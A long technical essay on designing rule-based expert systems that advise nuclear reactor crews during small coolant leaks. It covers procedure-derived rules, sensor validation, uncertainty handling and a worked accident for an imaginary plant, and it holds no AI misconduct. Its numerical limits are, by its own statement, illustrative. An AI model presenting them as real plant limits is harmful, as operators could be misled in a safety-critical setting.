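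The boundary may be harder to keep than it seems. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for late 2026, and its software inside plants can already connect to a station's procedures and maintenance history. An engineer who uses such a tool every day to find out why a pump has failed could easily turn to it during a leak, even though nobody has tested it for that use.

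## Turning emergency procedures into rules

Emergency procedures are often written in a form close to if-then rules. In the Westinghouse Owners Group's *Emergency Response Guideline Information Package* (1982), which Westinghouse prepared for the utilities that own its reactors, every step has two columns. The left column gives a check and its expected result, and the right column gives the action to take if the result is different. For example, if the pressure in one steam generator is 100 psi below the others, the crew goes to the procedure for a break in the secondary circuit. That step is already an if-then rule, but most steps need more work before they can be programmed.

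### Gathering the knowledge

Many of the checks require the crew to judge whether containment radiation is "normal", pressure is "stable or increasing" or temperature is falling "in an uncontrolled manner". A programmer must replace each phrase with a number and often a length of time. These values were never in the approved procedure, so whoever approves the procedure should approve them too.

The order of the steps also matters. Under the guidelines, the crew checks for a broken steam line before treating a high water level in the containment sump as a sign of a primary leak. A steam line that breaks inside the containment can also put water in the sump, so a rule copied from the sump step alone would misclassify such a break as a LOCA.

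The 1982 guidelines leave most limits blank, with footnotes on how each plant should work out its own. The values come from safety analyses. The NRC manual on Westinghouse plants works through one calculation, the primary pressure at which a sample plant with three loops should stop its coolant pumps. Stopping them cannot uncover the hole until steam has collected at the top of the steam generator tubes, so the aim is to find the highest pressure at which that could happen:

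- 1,085 psi, the setting of the lowest safety valve on the steam generators
- plus 33 psi, because the valve may need extra pressure to open fully
- plus 1 psi for the pressure drop along the steam line
- plus 27 psi, because the primary water must be slightly hotter than the secondary water to pass on its heat
- plus 30 psi for the pressure drop between the gauge and the top of the tubes

The total is 1,176 psi. The gauge may be wrong by 90 psi, or by 390 psi when an accident has filled the containment with heat and steam, so the limit becomes 1,266 psi in normal containment conditions and 1,566 psi in adverse ones.

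For this plant, primary pressure is a poor signal for when to stop the pumps. When a steam generator tube breaks, the pumps should keep running, but pressure can drop to 1,219 psi, and a rule based on pressure would stop them. The subcooling margin works better because it never drops below 37°F in the analysed tube break, and the limit in normal containment conditions is 17°F, which is zero plus the instrument error. The limit rises to 59°F in adverse conditions, but a broken tube should not cause those because it releases water into the secondary circuit. An engineer who copied only the final number would miss this reasoning and the manual's warning that the figures are an example and not for use at other plants.

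Operators know things that the documents leave out, such as which instrument responds first and how long a pump takes to affect the pressure. Designers can learn these from interviews and simulator sessions. *A Generic Task Approach to a Real Time Nuclear Power Plant Fault* (Hajek, Miller and colleagues, 1988) describes a program for boiling water reactors built around the Perry plant in Ohio. The researchers ran accidents on the plant's simulator and used the recorded data to refine the program's expected readings for each fault. Designers still need to check operators' knowledge against safety analysis, because an operator interviewed in 1979 would have given the rule about never letting the pressurizer fill without its exception.

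Some rules have to come from analysis because no operator has seen the accident. In *An Expert System Approach for Safety Diagnosis*, Erdmann and Sun (1988) built 70 rules from information on how plants respond to accidents and from probabilistic risk analysis, which works out the combinations of failures that could lead to damage. In *A Real-Time Expert System for Nuclear Power Plant Failure Diagnosis*, Naito, Sakuma and colleagues (1987) relied mainly on "deep" knowledge of how the plant works, including trees of how one failure leads to others. Their program diagnosed multiple failures on a simulator of a boiling water reactor. Rules like these can cover more combinations of failures than an operator can remember, but any mistake in the analysis carries over into the rules.

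Every rule therefore needs a record of its source. The Combustion Engineering Owners Group, a similar body for another make of PWR, kept such records for the limits in its guidelines. Each entry in its *Emergency Procedure Guideline (CEN-152) Engineering Limit Bases Document* (1996) gives the value, its use, the engineering limits behind it and any references. The format is a good model, but one entry lists no references, so using it does not guarantee that anyone knows where a value came from.

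The record should also include the date and the circumstances in which the rule does not apply. During a controlled cooldown, the 1982 guidelines have the crew stop the coolant pumps if the subcooling margin falls below its limit. According to the later NRC manual, the crew should leave the pumps running at that stage, because decay heat has dropped and the accumulators will inject sooner. Both sources are credible, and an engineer needs a dated record to find out which one a rule follows and why.

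Language models can speed up the first draft of the rules. *SOPRAG* (2026) describes a system for searching industrial operating procedures, in which a model extracts alarms, readings, equipment and statements that one thing causes or prevents another. That could give a rule writer a useful index. But one of the system's prompts instructs the model to avoid single numbers when it lists the important items, and a rule for stopping coolant pumps needs a numerical limit. An engineer would still have to compare every extracted rule with the procedure, including the surrounding steps.

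### From signals to facts

Correct rules can still give wrong advice if the instrument readings are false. The program therefore needs a layer that screens the readings before the rules use them as facts.

The simplest test is to compare sensors that measure the same thing. *On-line power plant signal validation technique utilizing parity-space representation and analytic redundancy* describes a method that finds a consistent subset of such readings. If three gauges show the primary pressure as 1,300, 1,310 and 1,720 psi, the method selects the first two, and the third becomes suspect. Analytic redundancy extends the comparison to different quantities that are physically related. For example, if water flows into a steam generator faster than steam leaves, the generator's water level should eventually rise.

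A majority can be wrong when one cause affects most of the sensors. Heat in the containment may make several level gauges err in the same direction, and the sample plant's pressure error rises from 90 to 390 psi in an accident. *Signal validation in nuclear power plants using redundant measurements* describes cross-checking groups of sensors that measure different quantities, which can expose a fault shared by most of the sensors in one group.

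Physical checks can also reject correct readings. At 1,300 psi water boils at about 577°F, so a reading of 620°F at the top of the core is too hot for liquid water, but steam that has passed over uncovered fuel can reach that temperature. A check that assumes the core is covered would reject the reading, even though it is the best evidence that the core is uncovered.

Sensors can also fail in ways that a single reading does not reveal. *Development of an expert system for signal validation* describes a program that looks for a wrong average, an abnormal amount of noise and a wrong response when the plant is disturbed. A working gauge normally fluctuates a little, so one that stops fluctuating may have frozen. The program compares each of these features with those of redundant sensors and with a prediction of how the sensor should behave. It detected all three problems in data from 12 steam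 generator sensors at a commercial plant. Erbay (1994), in *A PC-Based Signal Validation System for Nuclear Power Plants*, ran four methods side by side and used fuzzy logic to make the final decision. The methods that modelled changes over time performed best, which matters in an accident because almost every reading is changing.

Hajek and colleagues' program replaced a reading that failed its checks with a value that fit the suspected fault, then ran the diagnosis again. In their example of a leaking feedwater valve with a failed flow sensor, the diagnosis stayed the same and the warning about the sensor disappeared. This keeps the program running, but the new value agrees with the diagnosis only by design, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the replacement removes evidence against it.

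It is safer to mark a missing reading as unknown and have the rules use three values: true, false and unknown. The condition "A and B" is false if either part is false, even if the other is unknown. If one part is true and the other unknown, the result is unknown. "A or B" is true if either part is true. A missing reading then blocks only the conclusions that depend on it, and the program can report which reading is missing.

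The control room may have several signals for one valve, such as a command to close, a position reading and a flow reading. The program should treat these as separate facts and never infer the valve's position or flow from the command. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room, according to the NRC's *Task II.D*. Position sensors can also fail, so a rule should also use the temperature and level of the tank that collects water and steam from the relief valve. If that tank is heating up or filling, the valve is probably leaking, even if the panel shows it closed.

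### Eleven rules for a small leak

The rules below are for an imaginary PWR with pumps that can inject water at normal operating pressure. All limits are illustrative, and a real plant would have to derive its own. "The margin limit" means a subcooling margin of 17°F, or 59°F once containment pressure has risen by 5 psi.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Primary pressure is below 1,800 psi AND has fallen over the last two minutes | Conclude that the primary circuit is losing water or cooling too fast, and look for the cause |
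| R2 | One steam generator's pressure is at least 100 psi below the others' | Suspect a steam-line break or other secondary leak and recommend its procedure |
| R3 | Radiation is high in the condenser exhaust or in water drained from a steam generator OR one steam generator keeps filling after the crew cuts its feedwater | Suspect a broken steam generator tube and recommend its procedure |
| R4 | Containment radiation is high OR (sump level is high AND steam generator pressures are within 100 psi of each other) | Suspect a leak into the containment and recommend the LOCA procedure |
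| R5 | Primary pressure is below 2,300 psi AND (a relief valve's position sensor shows it open OR the relief tank is heating up or filling) | Suspect an open relief valve and recommend closing it or the block valve in line with it |
| R6 | A high-pressure injection pump is running AND at least 100 gallons a minute are flowing into the primary circuit | Conclude that injection is working |
| R7 | A safety injection signal has occurred AND R6 is false or unknown AND the crew has not deliberately reduced injection | Recommend checking the flow on another instrument, then starting pumps and opening valves as needed |
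| R8 | Injection is working AND the subcooling margin is below the margin limit AND the crew has not begun a controlled cooldown | Recommend stopping all coolant pumps |
| R9 | Primary pressure is above 2,000 psi and steady or rising AND the margin is above its limit AND pressurizer level is above 50% AND at least one steam generator can remove heat | Recommend reducing injection |
| R10 | The crew has reduced injection AND (primary pressure is below 1,750 psi OR the margin is below its limit OR pressurizer level is below 20%) | Recommend restoring full injection |
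| R11 | Temperature at the top of the core is above 1,200°F | Recommend the procedure for inadequate core cooling, ahead of all other advice |

R1 uses pressure rather than pressurizer level because the level can rise during a leak. A Westinghouse patent by Takeuchi, Gagnon and colleagues, *Expert system for surveillance, diagnosis and prognosis of plant operation*, includes a sample rule that treats a falling pressurizer level as a possible sign of a broken steam generator tube. Using a falling level this way is reasonable for a broken tube but not for leaks in general.

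R2 to R4 follow the diagnostic steps in the 1982 guidelines. R4 requires both high containment pressure and high radiation, as the guidelines do for a primary leak, because a steam-line break also raises the pressure. R5 is separate because a relief valve empties into its own tank, so the containment can look normal at first.

R6 is stricter than its source, the Westinghouse Owners Group guidelines. When the crew decides whether to stop the coolant pumps, the guidelines accept either a flow reading or a lit breaker light as evidence that an injection pump is running. The light shows that the pump has power, but the pump may still be pushing against a closed valve. When the flow meter fails, which left the toy program's screen blank, R7 tells the crew which fact to find out.

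At Three Mile Island, R9 would not have recommended throttling injection, because pressurizer level is only one of its four conditions and primary pressure was too low to meet another. R9 requires all four conditions to hold, while R10 needs only one sign of trouble. This difference follows the guidelines and favors injecting for too long, which is usually less dangerous than injecting too little. The gap between the 50% and 20% pressurizer levels keeps the advice from flipping back and forth around a single limit.

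Small errors in wording can change what a rule does. Tye and Amrouni, in *EXPRIME An Expert System to Analyse Primary Heat Transport System Accidents*, give sample rules for CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that uses heavy water. One rule concludes that there is a loss-of-coolant accident if primary pressure is low OR pressurizer level is low AND containment pressure is high OR there is radioactivity in the containment. They probably meant to require one sign from the primary circuit and one from the containment. But many programming languages apply AND before OR, so in those languages low primary pressure alone would satisfy the rule.

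The next rule classifies the LOCA as large if coolant flow is low or the reactor's neutron readings are high, and as small otherwise. The program can therefore conclude that the LOCA is small when the flow sensor has failed. Another rule places the break in the north loop if pressure is higher there than in the south loop, and in the south loop otherwise, even if the two pressures are equal. An ELSE branch is safe only when the program has established that the condition is false. If the condition is unknown, the program should reach no conclusion. Mistakes like these are easy to make and hard to see, so a rule base needs systematic checking before use.

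### Trends, delays and changing facts

A plain if-then rule uses readings from a single instant, but R1 and R9 depend on how pressure is changing. Suppose a slow leak lowers the pressure by 5 psi a minute and the program reads it every eight seconds. The pressure falls only about 0.7 psi between readings, so if the gauge fluctuates by 3 psi, comparing two successive readings gives almost no information about the trend. Over two minutes the drop is 10 psi, which is much easier to distinguish from noise. Measuring over a longer period gives fewer false alarms but delays the advice.

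The delay matters most for the coolant pumps. According to the NRC manual, analyses of small breaks found that the crew has more than two minutes between a signal reaching its limit and the point when the pumps must stop. The patent by Takeuchi and colleagues gives two minutes as an example interval between data fetches. With that setting, most of the available time could pass before the program detected the low margin. R8 should therefore use the latest validated reading, while R1 can wait for a trend.

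The history of a reading sometimes identifies the accident. When a steam line breaks, primary pressure may drop because the circuit is cooling too fast, then rise later if forced circulation stops. A program that keeps only the current value has no record of the drop. EXPRIME stores the last 30 minutes of important readings and creates a new fact, "pressure changed from low to high", which its rules can use. Hajek and colleagues also built their database to report trends and how long a reading had been outside its limit.

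When a reading changes, any conclusion that depends on it may no longer hold. The program can handle this by storing each conclusion with the facts that support it. If injection flow stops, R6's conditions are no longer met, so the program withdraws "injection is working" and the advice from R8 that depends on it. Withdrawing advice does not undo an action the crew has already taken. If they have stopped the coolant pumps and the margin then recovers, the program should withdraw the advice to stop them, but it should advise restarting them only when a separate rule's conditions are met.

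The Westinghouse guideline *SI Termination Following Excessive RCS Cooldown* (1982) shows when a crew must reverse an earlier decision. After stopping safety injection, the crew must restore it if they lose the subcooling margin or if pressurizer level unexpectedly drops by 10% of its full range. The guideline also warns that once the crew has reset the safety injection signal, injection will not restart automatically until someone resets the reactor trip breakers. A program that recommends reducing injection must therefore keep R10 active for as long as the reduction lasts.

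### When rules disagree

R3 and R4 can both be true, because a steam generator tube rupture (SGTR) can occur while water is also leaking into the containment. Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey has a procedure for this combination, *SGTR with LOCA*. The program should keep and display both diagnoses, since choosing only one in that case would discard a correct diagnosis.

Advice is harder, because the crew cannot follow two incompatible instructions. When rules conflict, inference engines often use general strategies, such as choosing the rule with the most conditions or the one that uses the newest fact. Neither strategy has much to do with safety, and the newest fact may come from a sensor that has just failed.

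Hajek and colleagues instead had their program set priorities by the plant's condition. Once the conditions for the emergency guidelines are met, those guidelines take precedence over procedures for particular events. The program keeps looking for the specific fault, and if it finds one, it can suggest a second procedure to run alongside the guidelines. Tye and Amrouni, who had a version of EXPRIME for each approach, preferred the opposite arrangement, with the symptom-based version mainly as a backup for when the event-based one could not reach a firm diagnosis. However, a firm diagnosis can be wrong, and in that case the backup would never be used.

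Among the rules in the table, R11 has the highest priority because a very hot core needs attention whatever the cause. Advice to maintain injection comes before advice to reduce it, and rules that identify an accident come last. If two recommendations still conflict, the program should show the crew the conflict and which reading would resolve it.

### Putting numbers on uncertainty

So far the rules treat every accepted fact as certain. Many expert systems instead attach a certainty factor to each conclusion, a number that expresses how strongly the evidence supports it. Tye and Amrouni use a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one rule indicates a small LOCA with a confidence of 0.8 and another does so with 0.75. EXPRIME first converts each confidence to odds:

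0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4

0.75 / (1 − 0.75) = 3

It multiplies them to get 12 and converts the result back:

12 / (12 + 1) = 0.923

The program combines two moderately strong signs into a stronger conclusion, assuming that the signs are independent. If both rules use the same pressure gauge, a single fault in the gauge produces both signs, and the program counts one piece of evidence twice.

The result also ignores how common the accident is. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that a LOCA was as likely as not before any evidence. If only one in a hundred alarms of this kind comes from a LOCA, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The evidence multiplies them by 12, which gives a probability of about 11%, not 92%. The starting odds would be higher after a safety injection signal, but someone has to estimate them.

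EXPRIME's method for passing uncertainty from one rule to the next has a more basic flaw. It takes the odds of the rule and, for each condition, multiplies by the condition's odds divided by the rule's odds. For a rule with a confidence of 0.8 and one condition with a confidence of 0.9, this gives

4 × (9 / 4) = 9

which converts back to 0.9. The rule's own confidence has cancelled out, so a conclusion from an uncertain rule is as certain as the evidence for it. Simply multiplying the two confidences would give 0.72. In Tye and Amrouni's own example, which has three conditions, the answer is a plausible 0.717 and the flaw is invisible.

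*Early fault detection and diagnosis for nuclear power plants* (1987), on a system at the Halden project, reports that certainty factors made diagnosis more flexible and robust, because the program could pursue several possible faults even when some data were missing. Hajek and colleagues used a coarser scale, from −3 for rejected to +3 for established, which avoids suggesting more precision than the experts had. Their program arranges faults in a tree, and when it rejects a general fault, it ignores every specific fault under it. This saves time, but a wrong rejection near the top rules out every fault below it. In their example, the program rejected a LOCA partly because pressure in the containment was not rising. A similar test in a PWR could wrongly reject a stuck relief valve in the first minutes of the accident.

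Fuzzy logic deals with vagueness. *Expert systems with fuzzy logic for intelligent diagnosis and control* argues that operators describe their methods in vague terms, and that turning those terms into exact numbers adds a source of error. In a fuzzy rule, "pressure is falling slowly" might be true to a degree of 0.7 and "pressurizer level is rising" to a degree of 0.4. The usual way to combine them with AND is to take the smaller value, so a rule with both conditions applies to a degree of 0.4.

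A crew could easily misread that 0.4 as a 40% chance of an accident. The value would also stay at 0.4 if the evidence about pressure became much stronger. Someone still has to decide where "slowly" begins and ends, which means choosing the shape of a curve instead of a single limit. Fuzzy rules work best for advice that can vary by degrees. A fuzzy version of R8 would still need a sharp limit, because the crew has to either stop the coolant pumps or leave them running.

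For decisions like that one, it is better to include the instrument error in the limit, as the 17°F and 59°F margins do, because engineers can measure the error and reviewers can check the sum. Certainty factors are better suited to ranking suspected faults on the screen, where a poor number changes the order of the list but not the advice about injection or pumps.

### What the crew should see

A recommendation needs an explanation that the crew can check against the panels. Erdmann and Sun's program showed messages about the accident and a diagram of the logical sequence. A supervisor with two minutes to decide needs to see the facts that led to the recommendation first. A full trace of the reasoning is useful to an engineer afterwards.

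Suppose R8 recommends stopping the coolant pumps. Two gauges put primary pressure at 1,300 and 1,310 psi, the water is at 570°F and containment conditions are normal. The program uses the lower pressure, so the subcooling margin is about 7°F. The explanation could look like this:

| Part | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Stop all coolant pumps (R8) |
| Evidence for | Margin 7°F, limit 17°F; injection flow 400 gallons a minute; no controlled cooldown under way |
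| Evidence against | A third pressure gauge reads 1,720 psi; if it is right, the margin is about 45°F and the pumps should keep running |
| Missing data | Sump level has failed validation; this affects the diagnosis but not this recommendation |
| Would change the advice | Margin above 17°F, or loss of injection flow |
| Source | Plant procedure and step, with the date of the latest approved version |

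The evidence against the conclusion is the part designers are most likely to leave out, because the program has already rejected the third gauge by the time R8 applies. It belongs on the screen because the crew may have information about the gauges that the program lacks, such as that technicians worked on two of them the day before. The screen should also show whether the missing data matter, since a long list of failed sensors is little help to the crew if most of them have no bearing on the decision.

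The program should construct these entries from the facts and rules it actually used. A language model could then put them into sentences. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote explanations for operators of a modular process plant from a structured table of faults and responses. It received only the fault, the equipment concerned and the required action, and a qualitative review found no invented equipment or faults. However, a model given only this information cannot mention a conflicting gauge reading. For a nuclear crew, it would also need the conflicting evidence and the missing data, and the screen should still show the original numbers beside its sentences. Experiments would have to test whether crews who see all this become better at rejecting bad advice.

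## A worked accident, from the first alarm to stable cooling

Applying the eleven rules to an accident shows what they leave out, even though they look reasonable in a table. The first fault appears before the accident begins.

The plant is an imaginary PWR that makes 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat. A hole 1.8 inches (45 mm) across opens in a cold leg, and one of the two high-pressure injection pumps fails to start. The condenser still works, so the steam system holds the primary water close to 547°F (286°C) after the trip. Fans cool the containment, and its pressure rises by less than 5 psi, so the margin limit stays at 17°F.

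The accident is invented, but most of the decision criteria are real. Walpole (2008), in *Supplement to Reply to Request for Additional Information*, sent the NRC emergency procedures from Indian Point 2, a PWR in New York State. The procedures give the limits that its crews used for all four decisions below.

### The arithmetic

According to standard steam tables, water at 1,450 psi (10 MPa) boils at 592°F (311°C). If a hot leg, the pipe that carries water out of the reactor, is at 572°F (300°C), its water has a margin of 20°F (11°C) before it boils. At 1,015 psi (7 MPa), water boils at 547°F (286°C). The steam system holds the primary water at that temperature, so the margin is zero.

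Steam tables and the figures for the imaginary plant use absolute pressure. Many control-room gauges measure from atmospheric pressure and read about 15 psi lower. A program that used these readings as absolute pressures would put the margin about 1.5°F too low at 1,300 psi and more than 4°F too low at 300 psi.

**Water.** The leak starts at roughly 100 kg/s and drops to about 40 kg/s as pressure falls towards 1,100 psi. The one working pump injects 25 kg/s, or about 400 gallons a minute. Suppose that ten minutes into the accident the circuit can lose another 60 tonnes before the fuel starts to uncover:

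40 − 25 = 15 kg/s lost

60,000 / 15 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

With no injection the same reserve would last 25 minutes. With both pumps running, the circuit would gain 10 kg/s.

**Heat.** The Way–Wigner formula, a common approximation, gives decay heat as a fraction of full power:

0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. An hour after shutdown from a year-long run, the formula gives 0.0622 × (0.194 − 0.032), or about 1.0% of full power, which is 30 MW. Boiling a kilogram of water at 1,015 psi takes 1.5 megajoules, so 30 MW boils about 20 kg/s. More complete calculations give decay heat closer to 1.3 to 1.5% at one hour, and at 1.5% the core boils 30 kg/s.

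Those figures are for water already at its boiling point. Injected water arrives cold and absorbs about 2.6 megajoules per kilogram before it leaves as steam, so the core can boil away only 11 to 17 kg/s of it. One pump can therefore keep up with boiling after an hour, and the threat to the fuel in this accident comes from liquid escaping through the hole.

### The rules at work

The table runs the rules exactly as written. "Margin" is the subcooling margin in the hot leg.

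| Time | Pressure, temperature, margin | Rules that apply | Advice shown | Crew's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 2,250 psi, 600°F, 53°F | R9 | Reduce injection | Ignore it, since nothing is injecting |
| 1 min | 2,100 psi, 600°F, 43°F | None | None | Respond to the low-pressure alarm |
| 3 min | 1,700 psi, 552°F, 61°F | R1, R6 | Circuit is losing water or cooling too fast; find the cause | Confirm the trip and send someone to the failed pump |
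| 5 min | 1,400 psi, 550°F, 37°F | R1, R4, R6 | Suspect a leak into the containment; use the LOCA procedure | Start the LOCA procedure |
| 8 min | 1,160 psi, 549°F, 14°F | R1, R4, R6, R8 | Stop all coolant pumps | Check injection flow, then stop them |
| 20 min | 1,050 psi, 550°F, zero | R4, R6, R8 | Stop all coolant pumps | Start cooling down at 80°F an hour |
| 45 min | 790 psi, 517°F, zero | R1, R4, R6 | As at 5 min | Start the second pump, now repaired |
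| 68 min | 600 psi, 486°F, zero | R1, R4, R6 | As at 5 min | Confirm that the accumulators are injecting |
| 2 h 12 min | 760 psi, 400°F, 113°F | R4, R6 | Use the LOCA procedure | Keep both pumps running |
| 2 h 50 min | 630 psi, 350°F, 142°F | R4, R6, then R10 | Restore full injection, as soon as one pump stops | Stop one pump and reject the advice |
| 6 h 10 min | 125 psi, 200°F, 145°F | R4, R6, R10 | Restore full injection | Switch to recirculated water |

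The diagnosis and the advice about the coolant pumps arrive in time, but much of the rest is wrong or missing. R9 holds throughout normal operation because none of its conditions requires injection to be running. R7 never reports the failed pump because flow from the other pump satisfies R6. R8 keeps advising the crew to stop the coolant pumps after they have stopped them.

R10 is worse because it treats any pressure below 1,750 psi as a reason to restore injection, even though a successful cooldown takes the plant far below that. From the moment the crew correctly stops a pump, the screen displays advice to reverse that decision. No rule covers the cooldown, the gradual reduction of injection or the switch to recirculated water.

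### Stopping the coolant pumps

At eight minutes the crew can stop the coolant pumps, leave them on or wait for a firmer diagnosis. Indian Point's crews stop them when at least one injection pump is running and the subcooling margin is below 23°F. The plant prints this criterion on the page facing every step, so it applies at whatever step the crew has reached. Forward chaining lets an on-screen expert system apply the criterion at any step too.

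NRC's *Implementation of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5* (1985) gives reasons for leaving the reactor coolant pumps on. The running pumps keep the pressurizer spray working, so the crew can control pressure without opening a relief valve. They also make it less likely that steam will collect at the top of the reactor vessel. These benefits are useful when a steam generator tube has broken, so a crew that isn't sure which accident it faces has some reason to hesitate to turn the pumps off.

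The crew has two minutes to stop the pumps after reaching the criterion, according to Westinghouse Owners Group calculations that use deliberately pessimistic assumptions. With realistic assumptions, the group found that crews could stop the pumps at any time, and the hottest fuel cladding reached only 1,255°F. The dangerous period in the calculations for a three-inch hole may therefore be due in large part to their assumptions.

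The group concluded that a crew that misses the criterion needs no special instructions, so R8 can give the same advice even if it fires after the two minutes are up. NRC staff accepted the group's methods but warned against treating the calculated values as absolute, and two minutes is still the right target.

If the crew wrongly leaves the reactor coolant pumps on, steam reaches them and they start to vibrate, as they did at Three Mile Island. If the crew stops the pumps in an accident that doesn't call for it, it loses the normal pressurizer spray. Steam may then form at the top of the reactor vessel when pressure drops and quickly push up the pressurizer level, which makes it look as if the coolant circuit is filling with water.

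### Choosing a cooldown rate

At 20 minutes the crew doesn't know whether the second injection pump will ever run. If they do nothing, pressure stays just above that of the steam generators, and the accumulators cannot inject. They need to bring the water down from 550°F to 486°F, where it boils at 600 psi:

| Cooldown rate | Accumulators start to inject | Reserve left if only one pump runs |
|---|---|---|
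| 100°F an hour | 58 min | 17 tonnes |
| 80°F an hour | 68 min | 8 tonnes |
| 50°F an hour | 97 min | None; it ran out at 77 min |

The calculation is rough because it leaves out opposing effects. Water shrinks as it cools, and by the time it reaches 486°F, this lowers the level as much as losing about another 14 tonnes. But lower pressure slows the leak and lets the pump inject more. The comparison still shows that a cooling rate that seems cautious can be more dangerous.

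Cooling slowly protects the reactor vessel. Fast cooling makes the inner surface of its thick steel wall contract before the rest, and the resulting stress, combined with high pressure inside, could extend a crack. In the procedures that Walpole sent, the cold legs must cool by less than 100°F an hour. For a vessel that has already cooled too fast, the Westinghouse guideline *SI Termination Following Excessive RCS Cooldown* sets a limit of 50°F an hour. A program therefore needs the vessel's recent temperature history before it can recommend a cooling rate.

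The steam generators must also have enough water. Indian Point requires more than 400 gallons a minute of feedwater until the level in at least one of them is high enough. Turning that much cold water into steam removes about 65 MW of heat. After an hour, decay heat accounts for 30 to 45 MW of that, and the rest can cool the plant.

If cooling were too slow, the thermometers at the top of the core would show it first. At 700 psi water boils at 503°F, so a steady reading of 550°F means either that steam has passed over uncovered fuel or that the thermometer is faulty. R11 triggers only at 1,200°F. One of the entry conditions in a plant's basis document for *Response To Inadequate Core Cooling* uses the same threshold, though another combines core temperature with the water level in the vessel. A program could usefully warn much earlier, at any reading above the boiling point. A cooldown that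 is too fast is easier to spot because the cold-leg temperature trend shows it directly.

### Reducing injection

By 2 hours and 12 minutes, the circuit is full again and both pumps are running. Stopping one pump saves water in the storage tank and reduces the pressure on a cooling vessel, but it also removes much of the margin, a loss that is easy to underestimate.

Once the circuit is full, pressure settles at the level where water leaks out as fast as it is injected. For water below its boiling point, flow through a small hole is roughly proportional to the square root of the difference between the actual pressure and the pressure at which the water would boil. Halving the injection therefore reduces that difference to about a quarter.

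Take the plant at 350°F, where water boils at 135 psi. The two pumps now inject 75 kg/s between them, and this hole passes 75 kg/s when the pressure is 497 psi above the boiling pressure:

- Two pumps: 135 + 497 = 632 psi. Water boils at 492°F, so the margin is 142°F.
- One pump: 135 + 497/4 = 259 psi. Water boils at 404°F, so the margin is 54°F.

The same calculation at 400°F gives a margin of 113°F with two pumps and only 39°F with one.

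Indian Point's limits fit this pattern. When two injection pumps are running but no coolant pumps or ordinary makeup pumps are, the crew may stop one injection pump only if the margin is above 138°F. They restart it if the margin then falls below a second limit, which is 52°F at pressures up to 400 psi. At 350°F, the imaginary crew would pass both tests, the second by just 2°F. At 400°F, they would fail the first test, and if they stopped the pump anyway, they would have to restart it. The close agreement is partly luck, because the calculation is for a different plant and assumes each pump's flow stays the same. But the calculation does show why a crew with over 100°F of margin should sometimes leave both pumps running.

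The second limit falls from 52°F to 19°F as pressure rises, probably because boiling temperature is much more sensitive to pressure at low pressures, so the same gauge error causes a larger error in the margin. R10's fixed limit of 17°F would be too low for most of this cooldown.

If the tank holds 1,000 tonnes of usable water, it lasts about 4 hours and 30 minutes with both pumps running throughout, and 6 hours and 10 minutes if the crew stops one at 2 hours and 50 minutes. At Indian Point, the crew may not stop the last pump unless a makeup pump is running and the margin is very large.

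If the crew stops a pump too early, the margin shrinks or they cannot hold the pressurizer level. The plant's crews therefore wait for pressure to settle or rise before they stop another pump. Later they deliberately lower the pressure to bring the margin closer to its limit, because the excess pressure drives water out of the hole.

### Switching to recirculated water

When the storage tank runs low, the pumps have to draw on the water collected at the bottom of the containment. The crew can switch now, wait, or slow the injection to gain time. Indian Point's crews start switching when the tank level falls below 9.24 feet, and they stop any pump still drawing from the tank at 3 feet, or 2 feet for the containment spray pumps. The longer they wait to switch after the level falls below 9.24 feet, the less time they have to fix a stuck valve.

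Switching too early can leave the pumps with too little water above their inlets. The signs are erratic flow, low pressure at the pump inlet and an abnormal sump level. These are also the plant's signs of debris blocking the sump. If debris is blocking it, starting a second pump could make matters worse, and the procedure warns against doing so.

Before the switch to recirculation, the crew checks that the containment water level is rising. In the imaginary accident, most of the tank's 1,000 tonnes should be there by now. If it isn't, the water has gone elsewhere. The NRC manual on Westinghouse plants describes one way this could happen. Valves fail, primary water bursts a low-pressure pipe outside the containment, and nothing collects in the sump to recirculate. Core damage follows soon after the tank empties. A program that compared the water leaving the tank with the water arriving in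 the containment could expose such a leak hours earlier.

The transfer also conflicts with R11, which puts its own procedure ahead of all other advice. Indian Point's crews complete the first 40 steps without delay before starting any procedure for restoring a threatened safety function. An engineer would need to write this exception to R11 into the priorities, because a crew that stopped halfway could lose the flow that the core depends on.

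### A relief valve shown closed while open

Now suppose the leak is through a pressurizer relief valve that has stuck open, instead of through a hole in the cold leg. The valve's position sensor falsely shows it closed. The valve releases 20 kg/s of steam at first. Once the pressurizer has filled, it releases about 40 kg/s of water, the same rate as the leak from the cold leg.

If R5 used only the position sensor, it would never apply. The crew would learn from R1 that something was wrong, but no rule would identify a cause. Paper procedures have the same weakness. In the procedures from Walpole, the crew checks that the relief valves are closed, closes any that are open when pressure is low, and uses the block valve if that fails. A crew that trusts the false reading would conclude that the valves are closed and move to the next step.

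R5 works here only because it also uses the tank that collects the discharge. Each kilogram of steam releases about 2.4 megajoules as it condenses, so 20 kg/s heats the tank at about 48 MW. If the tank holds 30 tonnes of water, its temperature rises by about 41°F every minute. R5 would apply within the first minute or so, earlier than any rule did in the cold-leg accident. When the crew closes the block valve, the leak ends and pressure stops falling, which confirms the diagnosis.

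If pressure keeps falling, the tank may be receiving steam from another valve. NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* describes relief and safety valves that discharge into the same tank, with block valves to isolate the relief valves. Operators can therefore tell from the tank that a valve is leaking, but not which one.

R4 is the most misleading rule because it is nearly right. After about five minutes at this rate, the tank would become hot enough to burst its safety disc, and water and radioactivity would spread into the containment. The program then uses R4 to report a leak into the containment and recommend the LOCA procedure. The procedure is suitable, but a crew that thinks a pipe has broken has no reason to try the one valve that would stop the leak. If the tank's instruments have also failed, R5 is neither true nor false, and the program should display a message that it cannot rule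 out an open relief valve.

The pressurizer level rises while pressure falls, as it did at Three Mile Island, and none of the eleven rules uses this combination as evidence. The crew can easily test whether a relief valve is the cause by closing the block valve, since they can open it again.

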